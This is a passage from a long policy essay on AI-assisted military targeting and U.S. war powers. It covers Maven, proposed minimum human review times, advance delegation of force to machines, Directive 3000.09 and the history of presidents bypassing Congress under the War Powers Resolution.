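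Both statements can be true of the final approval and still leave doubt about how much judgment goes into it. The law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but doesn't explicitly limit where they may use AI in reaching them (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining the term. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval might not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

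Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) reports that some Israeli soldiers in the Gaza war had only 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000. A person still had to approve the target, but had little time to look for evidence that the software was wrong.

Image recognition can fail in unfamiliar conditions. Just Security reports that in early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow. CSIS says the system has improved dramatically since exercises in 2023 and 2024.

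On the first day of the Iran war, an American missile hit an elementary school in Minab. *The Hour That Worked*, a guest commentary published by the British defense institute RUSI, puts the death toll at 156 or more, most of them children. Preliminary findings indicate that the military relied on data about nine years old, from when the building was part of a military compound. The commentary argues that the campaign's speed removed the point at which someone would have checked the data.

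According to later reporting by Just Security, commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence was out of date. If so, someone raised the problem in time, and more time might not have saved the school. When Just Security wrote, the Pentagon had not publicly completed its investigation, and there was no public finding that an AI error was to blame.

### Venezuela, and which targets are strategic

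AI also played some part in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Just Security and CSIS both cite press reports that the military used Claude, and CSIS adds that the military used it through a Palantir system. Neither says what Claude did, how many targets it helped to find or how long any step took. The reports are evidence that the military used AI in a strategic operation, but not that AI made the strategic decision.

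In Iran, Trump ordered the campaign and officers used Maven to carry it out. Most of the 13,000 targets were routine choices within that campaign, but killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was a strategic choice because the death of a head of state can change the course of a war. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, counts Khamenei among the targets that American and Israeli forces struck with Maven's help on the first day. Fast targeting software can therefore bring strategic and routine choices into the same process, even if people make both.

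Fast targeting may also make a president more willing to start a war, because a president who expects to hit 1,000 targets in a day may expect the war to be short. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Almost nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. The war lasted long enough for both houses of Congress to vote against it.

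### How much time a person needs

People tend to trust a machine's recommendation without checking it, a habit called automation bias. It grows stronger when they have less time. To judge a recommendation well, a person has to notice what is happening, understand it and anticipate what will happen next.

Because little research measures how long people take to understand a situation in combat, ARI relies on studies of drivers who take back control from automated cars. It reports that people need at least about three seconds to form a minimally effective picture of a situation. Their understanding keeps improving noticeably until about seven seconds, after which extra time helps less. ARI also cites research on combat identification in which delays of about ten seconds in updating positions significantly reduced people's ability to identify forces.

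ARI therefore proposes that Congress require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack itself. The rule would apply to attacks on people or on platforms such as ships and vehicles when time is not critical. It would exclude systems that intercept incoming rockets and shells. Commanders could waive it for operational reasons but would have to notify Congress.

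The evidence supports requiring some minimum time more clearly than it supports setting that minimum at five seconds. Unlike a driver watching the road, a targeting officer sees data that software has already interpreted. ARI imagines a naval officer who has time to read that a system is 94 percent confident, but not to ask what could explain the other 6 percent. ARI also argues in its policy paper that when the window is ten seconds or less, there is no meaningful difference between automatic and manual control. By that standard, five seconds is too short. ARI concedes that the five-second rule might not have prevented the Tornado shootdown and presents it as a minimum that the military could raise.

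Spending five seconds on each target would hardly have slowed the bombing of Iran. For 1,000 targets, that adds up to 83 minutes of one person's time, which many officers could share over a day. Five seconds would also have been too little time for any of them to find out that a military building had become a school.

A minimum review time for each decision doesn't prevent overload. Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy targets a week, or about one every 50 seconds, and people still have to validate them. The Cipher Brief suggests that militaries should treat an approval rate near 100 percent under heavy load as a warning that reviewers have stopped exercising judgment.

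The main objection to a mandatory delay is that rivals may not adopt one. ARI acknowledges that if China or Russia fields weapons that engage at machine speed, even five seconds would put American forces at a disadvantage. It replies that American forces already work with delays in data transmission, and that Aegis and Patriot leave supervisors a few seconds to intervene. This is a reasonable answer for current systems, but commanders facing an enemy whose weapons fired without a delay would have a strong reason to use the waiver routinely.

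### The weeks before a war

An engagement may take seconds, but the United States has so far taken much longer to go to war. A Navy photograph in Task & Purpose (2026) shows Cooper aboard an aircraft carrier in the Arabian Sea on February 7, 2026, three weeks before the attack on Iran. The raid on Venezuela followed four months of visible military action. On September 2, 2025, the United States began bombing boats that it accused of carrying drugs, and it also built up its naval forces in the Caribbean, according to Amnesty International USA's *Recommendations for FY27 National Defense Authorization Act NDAA Markup* (2026).

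These preparations gave Congress time to debate the use of force before either operation began. AI may shorten the planning, but ships still need days to cross an ocean, and troops need fuel and ammunition. This is good evidence that machine speed would still leave Congress a chance to act before a large war.

The evidence is weaker for a single strike. Members of Congress may see a fleet gather without knowing whether the president means to attack or only to threaten. The preparations can also be secret or misleading. On June 21, 2025, seven B-2 bombers flew from Missouri toward Iran while other bombers flew west over the Pacific as a decoy. The attack on Iran's nuclear sites took about 25 minutes, but according to the RUSI commentary, planners had spent years developing the bombs and matching them to their targets. The strike was over before Congress could respond, although people had made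 the main decisions behind it slowly.

The objection applies least well to cyber operations. They also need preparation, but satellites can't photograph the work of finding flaws and placing software implants inside foreign networks. Deeks cites a report that the National Security Agency proposed a system called TURBINE to manage "potentially millions" of these implants for spying and attack. Once the implants are in place, an official could order a strategic attack within minutes, and the public would see no military buildup beforehand.

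## Who has decided when a machine acts on orders given in advance

A system that responds within a second still needs people to build it, set its rules and switch it on. Delegation in advance means approving orders, rules or system settings that let subordinates or machines act later without a fresh decision. The most serious objection to the argument about machine speed is that, with such delegation, the machine only carries out a choice that people made months earlier, so Congress had plenty of time to take part.

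In Rozenshtein's cyber scenario, for example, officials approved the rules for the counterattack in advance. Before that, engineers had to write the software, lawyers had to review it, and Congress had to provide the money. Congress could have forbidden automatic counterattacks at any point during the months or years this took.

Some of Deeks's own work supports the objection. In a post on machine learning in military operations, Deeks argued that autonomy may centralize key military and legal decisions, because officials at headquarters will make more of them while the tools are being developed. A congressional committee can question those officials more easily than it can question an officer in the middle of a battle.

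The second premise can still be true, because it is only that no step *requires* Congress or a court to act. But its defenders then have to explain why having months in which to act isn't enough. They reply that the rules are secret, that the people who write them can't foresee every case, and that systems that learn may act in ways nobody approved.

### Nuclear orders for an emergency

Presidents faced a similar problem in the 1950s. A Soviet attack could have killed the president, or cut him off from his forces, before he gave an order to respond. On May 22, 1957, Dwight Eisenhower authorized certain commanders to use nuclear weapons without asking him first, and detailed instructions followed in 1959. The authority covered attacks on the United States or its forces abroad, but only when "the urgency of time and circumstances" did not allow a decision by the president or a successor.

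Eisenhower gave this power to seven military officials, as Deeks recounts in *(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers*. John F. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson kept his instructions in place, according to the Dupuy Institute, which studies military history.

Secrecy kept Congress and the public from having an informed debate about these orders, even though they had years to do so. In the 1964 presidential campaign, Barry Goldwater said that NATO's commander should have authority over short-range nuclear weapons. Johnson attacked the idea, although his own secret instructions already let commanders use nuclear weapons in an emergency. Historians did not publish documents proving the delegation until 1998, about 40 years after Eisenhower approved it.

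The orders also had a serious flaw. In October 1968 Johnson's advisers told him that if the United States came under attack and the president was dead or missing, the instructions then in force required commanders to launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if only one of them had attacked or the attack was not nuclear. Johnson approved new instructions that allowed a limited response.

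This history supports the objection in one respect, because people made the decision slowly and had years to correct it. It also weakens the objection, because only a few officials could take part. The comparison with machines is imperfect, because a commander who received a warning in 1960 could still doubt it and wait. An automated system would have followed the flawed instructions unless someone had programmed it to wait.

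### Whether a president may hand the decision to a machine

Deeks examined the legal side in *Delegating War Initiation to Machines* (2024), a short paper she discusses in UVA Law's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*. She is concerned with "hyperwar", in which attacks, such as those with hypersonic missiles, come so fast that governments may think only a machine can respond in time.

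A government might let its nuclear command system determine on its own when an attack is imminent and launch in response. It might also let its cyber systems respond to an attack on its military bases by triggering implants already hidden in the attacker's networks to cause physical damage. Deeks suggests that either arrangement may in effect delegate the decision to start a war to a machine instead of a general.

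If so, the machine raises the same legal questions as the older delegations: whether the Constitution allows them, whether Congress may limit them, and, if it may not, whether it can at least require the president to report them. Deeks leaves open whether existing law answers these questions for machines. She wants governments to check their own law before they build such systems, and she urges Congress to legislate for strong oversight.

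Even so, it seems clear that a president can't delegate a power he doesn't have. If he would need Congress's approval to order an attack himself, he also needs it to let software launch the attack under his rules. A system that only repels a sudden attack is therefore easier to justify legally than one that responds to a probe by disabling a country's air defenses. But lawyers disagree about how much a president may do alone, so they would also disagree about how much he may have software do.

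It is less clear whether a president can give such a power to a machine. Section 301 of title 3 of the U.S. Code lets a president assign his statutory functions to agency heads and other Senate-confirmed officials, which does not include software. However, the next section preserves any other right to delegate that a president has, and a president would probably rely on his role as commander in chief. Eisenhower's orders are only a partial precedent for that, because he gave the power to officers who had sworn an oath and were subject to court-martial.

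Government lawyers might instead deny that anyone delegated the decision. They could say that the software is a weapon, like a naval mine, and that the person who activated it made the decision. This is persuasive for a mine, which can only explode, but less so for a system that chooses among watching an intruder, blocking it and attacking a foreign military. The mine theory would also help Congress in one way, because a committee would know whom to question about the decision.

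Congress delegates war powers too. *Delegating War Powers* (2024), an article in the *Southern California Law Review*, notes that every major U.S. war of the last 60 years began under authority that Congress had delegated to the president. Americans accepted this practice only late in the country's history. An automated system could therefore act after a long chain of delegation: Congress authorizes force in general terms, the president passes the authority to a commander, and the commander approves the software's settings. Members who voted for the open-ended 2001 authorization may have left office long before a machine acts under it.

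Deeks warns that delegation can weaken civilian control, produce actions the president did not intend, and hide who made a decision. She found gaps in what Congress, and even presidents, know about the delegations in force. A new president could therefore inherit standing orders without knowing about all of them. Presidents have also resisted some of Congress's attempts to limit their power to delegate decisions that could lead to armed conflict.

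In the defense act for fiscal 2025, Congress declared a policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring deliberate human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders. The provision creates no penalty or approval procedure, but it shows that Congress can take a position on an automated system before anyone builds one.

### The cyber policy that Congress could not read

In 2018 the first Trump administration adopted a strategy called Defend Forward, under which Cyber Command works inside foreign networks to stop attacks at their source. Barack Obama's 2012 policy had given other agencies a say in offensive operations and required the president to approve those likely to have significant consequences. The new strategy needed faster approval. The table lists the main steps in the change, including the three defense acts that Ravert examines.

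| Date | Step | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Defense act for fiscal 2018 | Required reports to Congress within 48 hours of sensitive military cyber operations, and a briefing every quarter |
| August 2018 | National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13) | Let the president delegate approval of some cyber operations to the defense secretary |
| August 2018 | Defense act for fiscal 2019 | Confirmed the military's authority to conduct cyber operations short of hostilities |
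| December 2019 | Defense act for fiscal 2020 | Limited the 48-hour reports to riskier operations, and required the White House to let members read its cyber policy |
| March 2020 | White House disclosure | Let members of Congress read NSPM-13 |

NSPM-13 is classified, but Paul Ney, then the Defense Department's general counsel, said in 2020 that it allowed the president to give the defense secretary "well-defined authorities" for operations in which time mattered. As Ney described it, the authority went to people, who could still consider each operation. But the president made his own decision when he signed the delegation, rather than on the day of an operation.

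The defense act of August 2018 also settled a dispute over whether secret military cyber operations count as covert action. When the government acts secretly and intends to deny its role, the law on covert action normally requires a written finding by the president and a report to the intelligence committees. Congress classed the cyber operations as "traditional military activities", which that law exempts. The Pentagon could then act without a new finding each time, and it reported to the defense committees instead.

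Before the midterm elections that November, Cyber Command disrupted the networks of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization that spread propaganda online. Congress had helped make such operations easier, but its members had not seen the president's rules for approving them. House members of both parties asked for the policy in writing in 2019. When that failed, Congress used the next defense act to demand access. Members did not read the policy, NSPM-13, until about 19 months after Trump signed it.

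Matthew Waxman, a law professor at Columbia University, takes a more favorable view of Congress's role. In *Cyberattacks and the Constitution*, he argues that worries about presidents acting alone in cyberspace are misplaced, because Congress pressed the military to build offensive tools, clarified its authority and required reports. He thinks few, if any, cyberattacks are exercises of the power to make war, because they rarely endanger American lives or seem likely to provoke a conventional attack.

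Waxman also doubts that Congress could usefully approve cyber operations one at a time. A bombing campaign has a visible start, so Congress can vote on whether to begin it, but Defend Forward consists of constant, mostly invisible activity against several countries at once. For that kind of conflict he prefers general rules and reports, and he points out that Congress can regulate intelligence work, foreign commerce and military organization without first winning an argument about war powers.

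Waxman's account answers the second premise well for small operations, because Congress chose the general rules in advance. It is less convincing for an automated system that could disable a country's air defenses, because such an attack is much closer to an ordinary act of war. Ravert reads the same three laws less favorably than Waxman, concluding that Congress pushed for a more aggressive strategy while weakening the oversight needed to tell whether it worked.

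The order of events in 2018 also counts against the objection. Congress took part early enough, but it voted to confirm the military's authority without having read the policy that would govern its use. Automation could further reduce the number of people who have a say. Deeks expects autonomous cyber tools to shift influence toward defense ministries and away from diplomats, intelligence officials and justice departments, unless civilian officials from those agencies insist on helping to write the rules.

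### Cases that nobody foresaw

Even if Congress could read every rule, it would not know everything a machine might do. Deeks borrows part of her definition of autonomy from the legal scholar Tim McFarland, who says people are more likely to call a system autonomous if observers can't foresee the exact steps it will take. Anyone who approves such a system approves a range of possible actions, including some they have not imagined.

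An accident can trigger a rule that allows a robot to return fire, even if the rule seems reasonable. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force*, Deeks (2018) repeats a scenario from a *New York Times* blog in which Estonian and Russian patrols meet on their snowy border, each with an armed robot. An Estonian soldier trips and fires his rifle by mistake, and the Russian robot treats the shots as an attack.

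In its 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, the Pentagon recognized that these weapons could harm people or objects their operators had not meant to attack, which it called an "unintended engagement". According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the policy listed possible causes of failure, including jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield".

Older automated weapons follow fixed instructions, so engineers can trace a mistake to a particular rule. Newer systems instead derive their own rules from the examples they are trained on. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston that would do poorly on images of Russia or Germany because the landscapes differ. The model could assign high confidence to a wrong answer, and its operator might not notice the error.

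Some systems also continue to learn after deployment, so a system that officials approve in January might behave differently by June. A military can avoid this by freezing the software and reviewing each update, but a frozen model can still fail in conditions its designers never tested.

Deeks adds that an enemy can corrupt the data a system relies on. Her policy brief appears in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (Erskine, 2025), a set of recommendations to the Australian government. She advises senior leaders to give clear instructions about whether domestic law lets them delegate the use of force to a machine, and under what standards. She also says governments should hesitate to deploy systems that are no more accurate than people, because an enemy may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's.

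These problems weaken the claim that people had already decided everything. An official who approves a return-fire rule has not decided to shoot at an Estonian who tripped, but has accepted some risk of mistakes. Congress can judge that kind of risk in advance. Members don't need to predict every failure to conclude that a machine should never attack a foreign power grid on its own. Unpredictability is therefore a good reason to set firm outer limits, and it doesn't justify going without a vote.

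### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main rules for autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued it in November 2012, and the department last revised it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is meant to make failures less likely and less harmful.

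The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 revision, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that the directive requires senior officials to approve certain kinds of autonomous weapon. It doesn't ban such weapons or require a person to approve each attack, though Horowitz says people commonly believe it does.

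Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions and design it so that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Senior officials must approve the most sensitive systems before formal development and again before the military fields them. Many systems are exempt from this review, including supervised defenses that protect ships and bases from incoming missiles.

Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the deputy defense secretary can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need". As of 2019, no weapon had been required to go through the review. Either no proposed weapon had been autonomous and lethal enough to need it, or the department had waived it for any that was. Pentagon officials have since been less clear about whether any weapon has gone through the review.

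No step in this process needs approval from Congress, and a deputy secretary can rewrite the directive without a vote. Congress does require the department to report any change within 30 days and to send regular reports on lethal autonomous weapons through 2029. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, so it would not apply to an automated counterattack like the one in Rozenshtein's scenario.

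On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending in July, according to Tan (2026) in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, and it is unclear whether the department met the September 3 deadline.

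The new definitions could matter as much as the rules. Tan writes that people still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. CSIS wants the definition to cover the whole chain of software, from detecting a target to attacking it. Under the current definition, Maven is not an autonomous weapon, because an officer still gives the order to strike. The wider definition could bring under review software that shapes thousands of decisions, even though it fires nothing itself.

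### A check that has to come earlier

The second premise is mostly correct about current law. Congress must fund these systems, but the rules under which a machine acts usually don't need its approval. The premise is wrong if it means that Congress never has a chance to intervene, because it has one months or years before an attack, while officials are choosing what to build and permit.

Congress can easily miss that chance. It gets some warning when a fleet crosses an ocean, but a new rule for a machine may be a few lines in a classified document. Approving the rule does not trigger the president's duty to report under the War Powers Resolution. Courts can do little at this stage either, because a rule that nobody has used yet has probably not injured anyone who could sue.

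The opportunity also shrinks with time. ARI argues that a program gains supporters once it is under way, and that the military comes to depend on the equipment and adapts its methods to it. Congress could still change the rules, but it would have to take a working tool away from commanders who had planned around it.

The Pentagon's proposed Autonomous Warfare Command shows how this can happen. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on September 30, 2026, as a single headquarters for the military's scattered drone programs. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo that calls for officials to confer with Congress about the command's powers by December 31, and for the command to begin initial operations by October 1, 2027.

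Congress has real power over a new command of this kind because the command needs authorization by statute, and lawmakers have months to set conditions. But according to the memo, if Congress does not pass legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". He can delegate only authority he already has, so he could not create the full command this way, though he might be able to set up much of its work before Congress votes.

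## How presidents weakened the War Powers Resolution, 1973 to 2025

Presidents used force without waiting for Congress decades before the military had AI. That history supports the argument about machine speed if they did so because crises moved too fast for a vote, but if they usually had time to ask Congress and chose not to, faster machines will change less than the argument implies.

### Truman in Korea

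North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950. Harry Truman ordered the Navy and Air Force to give the South their full support, and he and his advisers consulted congressional leaders only the next day, according to *War Powers and the Return of Major Power Conflict*, a law journal article. The decision was popular, including in Congress. Truman's advisers then considered asking Congress for a resolution but decided against it, partly because friendly leaders there feared that a request would undermine the president's claim that he didn't need one.

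Secretary of State Dean Acheson made the legal case afterward, in a July 3 memorandum to Congress that listed 85 earlier occasions on which presidents had used the military on their own authority. Nearly all were far smaller than a war in Korea. A 1951 report of the administration's views added that repelling aggression "cannot wait upon congressional debate", but conceded that "practical necessities" had largely shaped this view of the Constitution.

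The need to act quickly can explain Truman's first orders in the Korean War, but the war lasted three years. It killed nearly 40,000 Americans and well over a million Koreans, as Waxman notes in *War Powers Reform* (2024). Congress paid for the war and extended the draft but never voted to authorize it, although Waxman thinks it almost certainly would have if Truman had asked.

The Korean War badly hurt Truman's party in the 1952 elections, and his successors usually went to Congress before sending large armies to fight. But they kept his central claim that a president may use force to advance American foreign policy without first asking Congress.

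### Reports that start no clock

Congress wrote the War Powers Resolution to limit that claim, and the first disputes were about what counted as consulting Congress. In May 1975 Cambodian patrol boats seized an American merchant ship, the *Mayaguez*, and within three days Gerald Ford sent forces to retake it. He had congressional leaders notified before the operation began and held that this met the requirement to consult. The prevailing view in Congress was that a president had to ask for its opinion before deciding.

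Presidents filed 168 reports under the Resolution between 1975 and March 2017. The Congressional Research Service found that only Ford's report on the *Mayaguez* cited section 4(a)(1), the clause on hostilities that starts the 60-day clock. The citation did not constrain Ford, because the fighting had ended before he filed.

Other presidents have typically described their reports as "consistent with" the Resolution. The phrase lets a president inform Congress without admitting that American forces have entered hostilities or that the law binds him. The Resolution's 60-day clock should still start, since it also runs from the day a report on hostilities was due, but someone has to insist that the report was due, and Congress has rarely wanted to.

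Congress did insist once that the War Powers Resolution's clock had started. Ronald Reagan had sent Marines to Lebanon as peacekeepers in 1982, and they came under fire the following summer. In September 1983 Congress passed a law that set the start date as August 29, but to get Reagan's signature, it also authorized the Marines to stay for another 18 months.

A month later Reagan landed about 1,900 troops on the Caribbean island of Grenada after a violent change of government. He reported the invasion to Congress "consistent with" the Resolution. The House voted 403 to 23 to declare that the Resolution's 60-day clock had started, and the Senate voted 64 to 20 to attach a similar measure to a debt bill. But the Senate never acted on the House measure, and negotiators dropped its own from the final bill. A White House spokesman said a law was unnecessary because the combat troops would be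 out in time. Those troops had left by December 15, 51 days after the landing.

A president can comply with the 60-day limit by finishing early, and the limit may have encouraged Reagan to hurry. But the limit also lets a president treat the 60 days as permission to fight without Congress's approval. In December 1989, George H. W. Bush sent 14,000 troops to Panama to join 13,000 already there, notifying congressional leaders a few hours beforehand. Congress was out of session, and when it returned in late January, the operation was essentially over. The House then passed a resolution praising Bush.

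A president can also treat a long conflict as a series of short ones. In 1987 and 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, the Navy escorted Kuwaiti oil tankers through the Persian Gulf and clashed repeatedly with Iranian forces. The Reagan administration maintained that the clashes were isolated incidents and did not add up to hostilities. Critics call this practice "salami slicing", because if the 60-day clock restarts with every clash, it never runs out. Rebecca Ingber, a law professor, cites similar complaints about the Obama and Biden administrations in *The Insidious War Powers Status Quo* (2024).

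### The test for a "war"

The clock limits how long a president may fight without Congress's permission. The executive branch uses a separate test, the nature, scope and duration test, to decide whether he needed permission to begin. The test comes from the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the executive branch on the limits of presidential power.

The Justice Department's *Authority to Use Military Force in Libya* (2011) sets out the office's two-part test: whether the operation would serve an important enough national interest, and whether its "anticipated nature, scope, and duration" would make it a war in the constitutional sense. In general, only prolonged and substantial fighting counts as war, typically with American personnel at significant risk for a substantial period.

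Government lawyers had accepted some upper limit for years before they said so publicly. In 1970 William Rehnquist, a Justice Department official who later became chief justice, wrote in a memorandum that presidents must go to Congress for hostilities that "reach a certain scale". Administrations mostly kept this view private during the Cold War. *War Powers and the Return of Major Power Conflict* suggests that one reason was American strategy, which relied on the threat that a president could launch nuclear weapons at once. A public admission that he might need a vote would have been hard to reconcile with that threat.

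Walter Dellinger, who led the office under Bill Clinton, made the test public in 1994 to justify sending up to 20,000 troops to Haiti. In doing so, he conceded that some operations need Congress's approval. He also stressed facts that made Haiti an easy case. The country's legitimate government had consented, the risk of serious casualties was low, and there would be no preparatory bombing.

Later lawyers kept the test but applied it to operations that lacked many of those facts. In 1995 the office approved sending 20,000 ground troops to Bosnia, while acknowledging that ground troops were "more problematic" than aircraft or ships. Libya's government did not consent to the 2011 bombing, but the United Nations Security Council had authorized it. The office also approved Donald Trump's 2018 bombing of Syrian chemical weapons sites, which had neither Syria's consent nor a UN mandate.

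Ingber traces this drift to the way government lawyers work. No single factor in the test is essential, so each opinion can do without one or two, and the next opinion starts from there. Lawyers also rarely write down a refusal, because a president who drops a plan no longer needs a memo. The files therefore contain mostly approvals for later lawyers to build on.

### How silence became precedent

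The Libya opinion shows how the executive branch uses past military operations as legal authority for new ones. Its lawyers reasoned that a long pattern of presidential action that Congress had not stopped is evidence of what the Constitution means. Their examples included the bombing of Libya in 1986, the invasion of Panama in 1989 and the air war over Yugoslavia in 1999. They also relied on a justification from 1950, that keeping the United Nations effective is a "paramount" American interest.

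They also cited the War Powers Resolution itself, arguing that a law requiring a report within 48 hours and an end to the fighting after 60 days makes sense only if presidents may start fighting without permission. Section 2 of the statute is an obstacle to this reading because it names only three grounds for entering hostilities, but the Justice Department treats it as a statement of policy that does not limit the president.

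Ingber objects that Congress wrote in section 2 that presidents may act "only" on those grounds, and in section 8 that the law gives them no new power. In her view, government lawyers have read restrictions as permission.

The use of past operations as precedents is the strongest link between this history and Rozenshtein's prediction that each AI operation would set a precedent for the next. Presidents' lawyers have relied on such precedents for decades, but the operations did not have to be fast. The two they relied on most for Libya were air campaigns that lasted 17 days and about two months.

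### Kosovo and the tied vote

On March 24, 1999, the United States and its NATO allies began bombing Yugoslavia to stop its violence against ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. The day before, the Senate had voted 58 to 41 for a nonbinding resolution in support of air strikes. The House did not settle on a position even after five weeks of bombing. On April 28 it voted on four measures:

- It rejected a declaration of war by 427 to 2.
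- It rejected an order to withdraw American forces by 290 to 139.
- It voted 249 to 180 to bar money for ground troops unless Congress authorized them.
- It split 213 to 213 on the Senate's resolution in support of the air war, which therefore failed.

Congress then passed an emergency spending bill with billions of dollars for the operation. When the 60th day came on May 25, Clinton neither stopped the bombing nor claimed the 30-day extension. According to Waxman's summary, the Justice Department argued that Congress had given enough approval by paying for the war. Section 8 of the Resolution is supposed to rule out inferring approval from funding. Yugoslavia accepted NATO's terms on June 10, 78 days after the first strikes.

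The effect of the tied vote depended on who had to act first. Clinton had already begun the war, so the tie let it continue, but it would have kept the United States out if he had needed the House's permission to begin. The members had plenty of time to think, and a faster Congress would still have been evenly divided.

### Libya and the meaning of "hostilities"

Barack Obama began bombing Libya on March 19, 2011, to protect civilians from Muammar Qaddafi's forces. He reported to Congress within 48 hours and described the strikes as limited in "nature, duration, and scope". By March 31 the United States had handed the lead to NATO, but American aircraft continued to take part.

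The 60 days ran out in May. Obama's administration told Congress that the limit did not apply because the operation no longer amounted to hostilities. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that there were no American ground troops, no sustained exchanges of fire with Libyan forces and little risk of American casualties. But the members of Congress who drafted the law had chosen the word "hostilities" over "armed conflict" because they thought it was somewhat broader.

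The operation also grew beyond the description used to justify it. The Justice Department's lawyers had assumed that removing Qaddafi was not a military objective. The Cato Institute argued during the war that the goal had shifted to regime change. It quoted Jack Goldsmith, a former head of the Office of Legal Counsel, who wrote that as the days passed it became "harder and harder" to present the mission as limited. The test depends on what a president expects at the start, so it does little to restrain a war that turns out larger than planned.

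### Weapons that keep Americans out of danger

Koh's argument would have been much harder to make if American soldiers had been dying in Libya. The nature, scope and duration test formally covers the casualties that American forces inflict as well as those they suffer, but in practice it has also depended mainly on the danger to Americans and the chance of a larger war. Government lawyers generally regard air and naval operations as less risky in both respects, since aircraft can strike from a distance and leave. Goldsmith and Waxman have written that the test made constitutional room for "light-footprint warfare".

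Obama's drone campaign against terrorist groups took this furthest, because the aircraft had no pilots on board. He also had less need for narrow readings of the Resolution, because its 60-day limit does not apply to force that Congress has authorized. His administration relied largely on the 2001 authorization against those responsible for the September 11 attacks. The executive branch stretched that authorization to cover groups that did not exist in 2001, on the theory that they had joined the original enemy.

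A drone crew may have only minutes to fire before a target moves, but the campaign continued throughout Obama's eight years in office, which gave Congress ample time to rewrite the authorization. Similarly, a military AI system would take individual actions too fast for outsiders to review, under a policy that lasts for years.

In January 2020 an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, one of Iran's most powerful generals, near Baghdad's airport. The Trump administration said he had been planning imminent attacks on Americans, but critics disputed this. The Office of Legal Counsel applied its usual test and concluded that Trump had not needed Congress's approval. The administration also cited the 2002 authorization for the war against Saddam Hussein's Iraq.

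The Soleimani strike itself put almost no Americans at risk, but Iran responded five days later by firing ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq, and more than 100 American service members suffered brain injuries. A weapon can therefore be safe for its operators and still expose many others to retaliation.

*War Powers and the Return of Major Power Conflict* points out that lawyers must also weigh the risk that a small strike will escalate, which could make the test stricter in a conflict with a major power. It cites CSIS war games in which a war with China over Taiwan caused 6,900 to 10,000 American casualties in the first four weeks. By that reasoning, a cyberattack on Chinese air defenses might need Congress's approval even if no American was in danger when it began. The article predicts that presidents would then press their lawyers to loosen the test, much as Truman's administration adapted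 its legal views to the early Cold War.

### Three operations in 2025

Trump used three of the older techniques within a single year. On March 15 he began bombing the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen that had attacked ships in the Red Sea since late 2023. He announced a truce on May 6, the 53rd day of the campaign, before the 60-day limit was reached.

The June attack on Iran's nuclear sites lasted one night. Trump reported it to Congress as "consistent with" the War Powers Resolution. Six days after the attack, the Senate voted 53 to 47, nearly along party lines, to reject a resolution that would have required him to get approval for further strikes, as Ruhl recounts.

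The strikes on alleged drug boats began on September 2 and passed the 60-day mark in early November. The administration told members of Congress that the strikes were not hostilities, because the people on the boats could not endanger American forces, which were firing mostly from drones. This went further than Koh's argument about Libya, whose army had some ability to shoot back. Under the new reading, the law does not cover attacks on people who can't shoot back. The strikes continued, and by the end of the year they had killed more than 100 people.

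### Was there time to ask?

One way to judge whether speed was the cause is to compare how much warning a president had with how long Congress needs to act. Congress passed the 2001 authorization in three days, when the country was shocked and united. A contested vote might take several weeks.

| Case | Warning before the first use of force | Time to ask Congress? |
|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950 | A few days | Not before the first orders, but ample time afterward |
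| *Mayaguez*, 1975 | Less than three days | Barely |
| Grenada, 1983 | About a week | Only for an emergency vote |
| Kosovo, 1999 | Weeks of peace talks | Yes; the Senate voted the day before |
| Libya, 2011 | Three weeks | Yes, although the last two days were urgent |
| Obama's drone campaign | Years | Yes for the policy, no for many single strikes |
| Soleimani, 2020 | Disputed | Unclear |
| Houthis, 2025 | More than a year | Yes |
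| Iran's nuclear sites, 2025 | Years of planning | Yes, but an open vote could have cost surprise |
| Drug boats, 2025 | No sudden emergency | Yes |

Speed is a good explanation for the start of the Korean War and for the *Mayaguez*, and perhaps for Grenada and Soleimani. It explains little about the other six. The evidence is unusually direct for the strikes on the Houthis, because officials discussed the plans in a group chat to which they had accidentally added a journalist. One of them, Joe Kent, wrote that nothing time-sensitive was driving the schedule and that they would have the same options a month later.

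Libya is the most instructive case because the crisis built over weeks before it became urgent. The Security Council condemned Qaddafi's violence on February 26. The Senate did the same on March 1 and urged the Council to consider a no-fly zone. By March 17 Qaddafi was threatening to take the city of Benghazi "house by house", and Obama later said that waiting one more day could have meant a massacre. It was too late by then to begin a debate in Congress, but Obama could have begun one two weeks earlier and asked for authority to use if he needed it.

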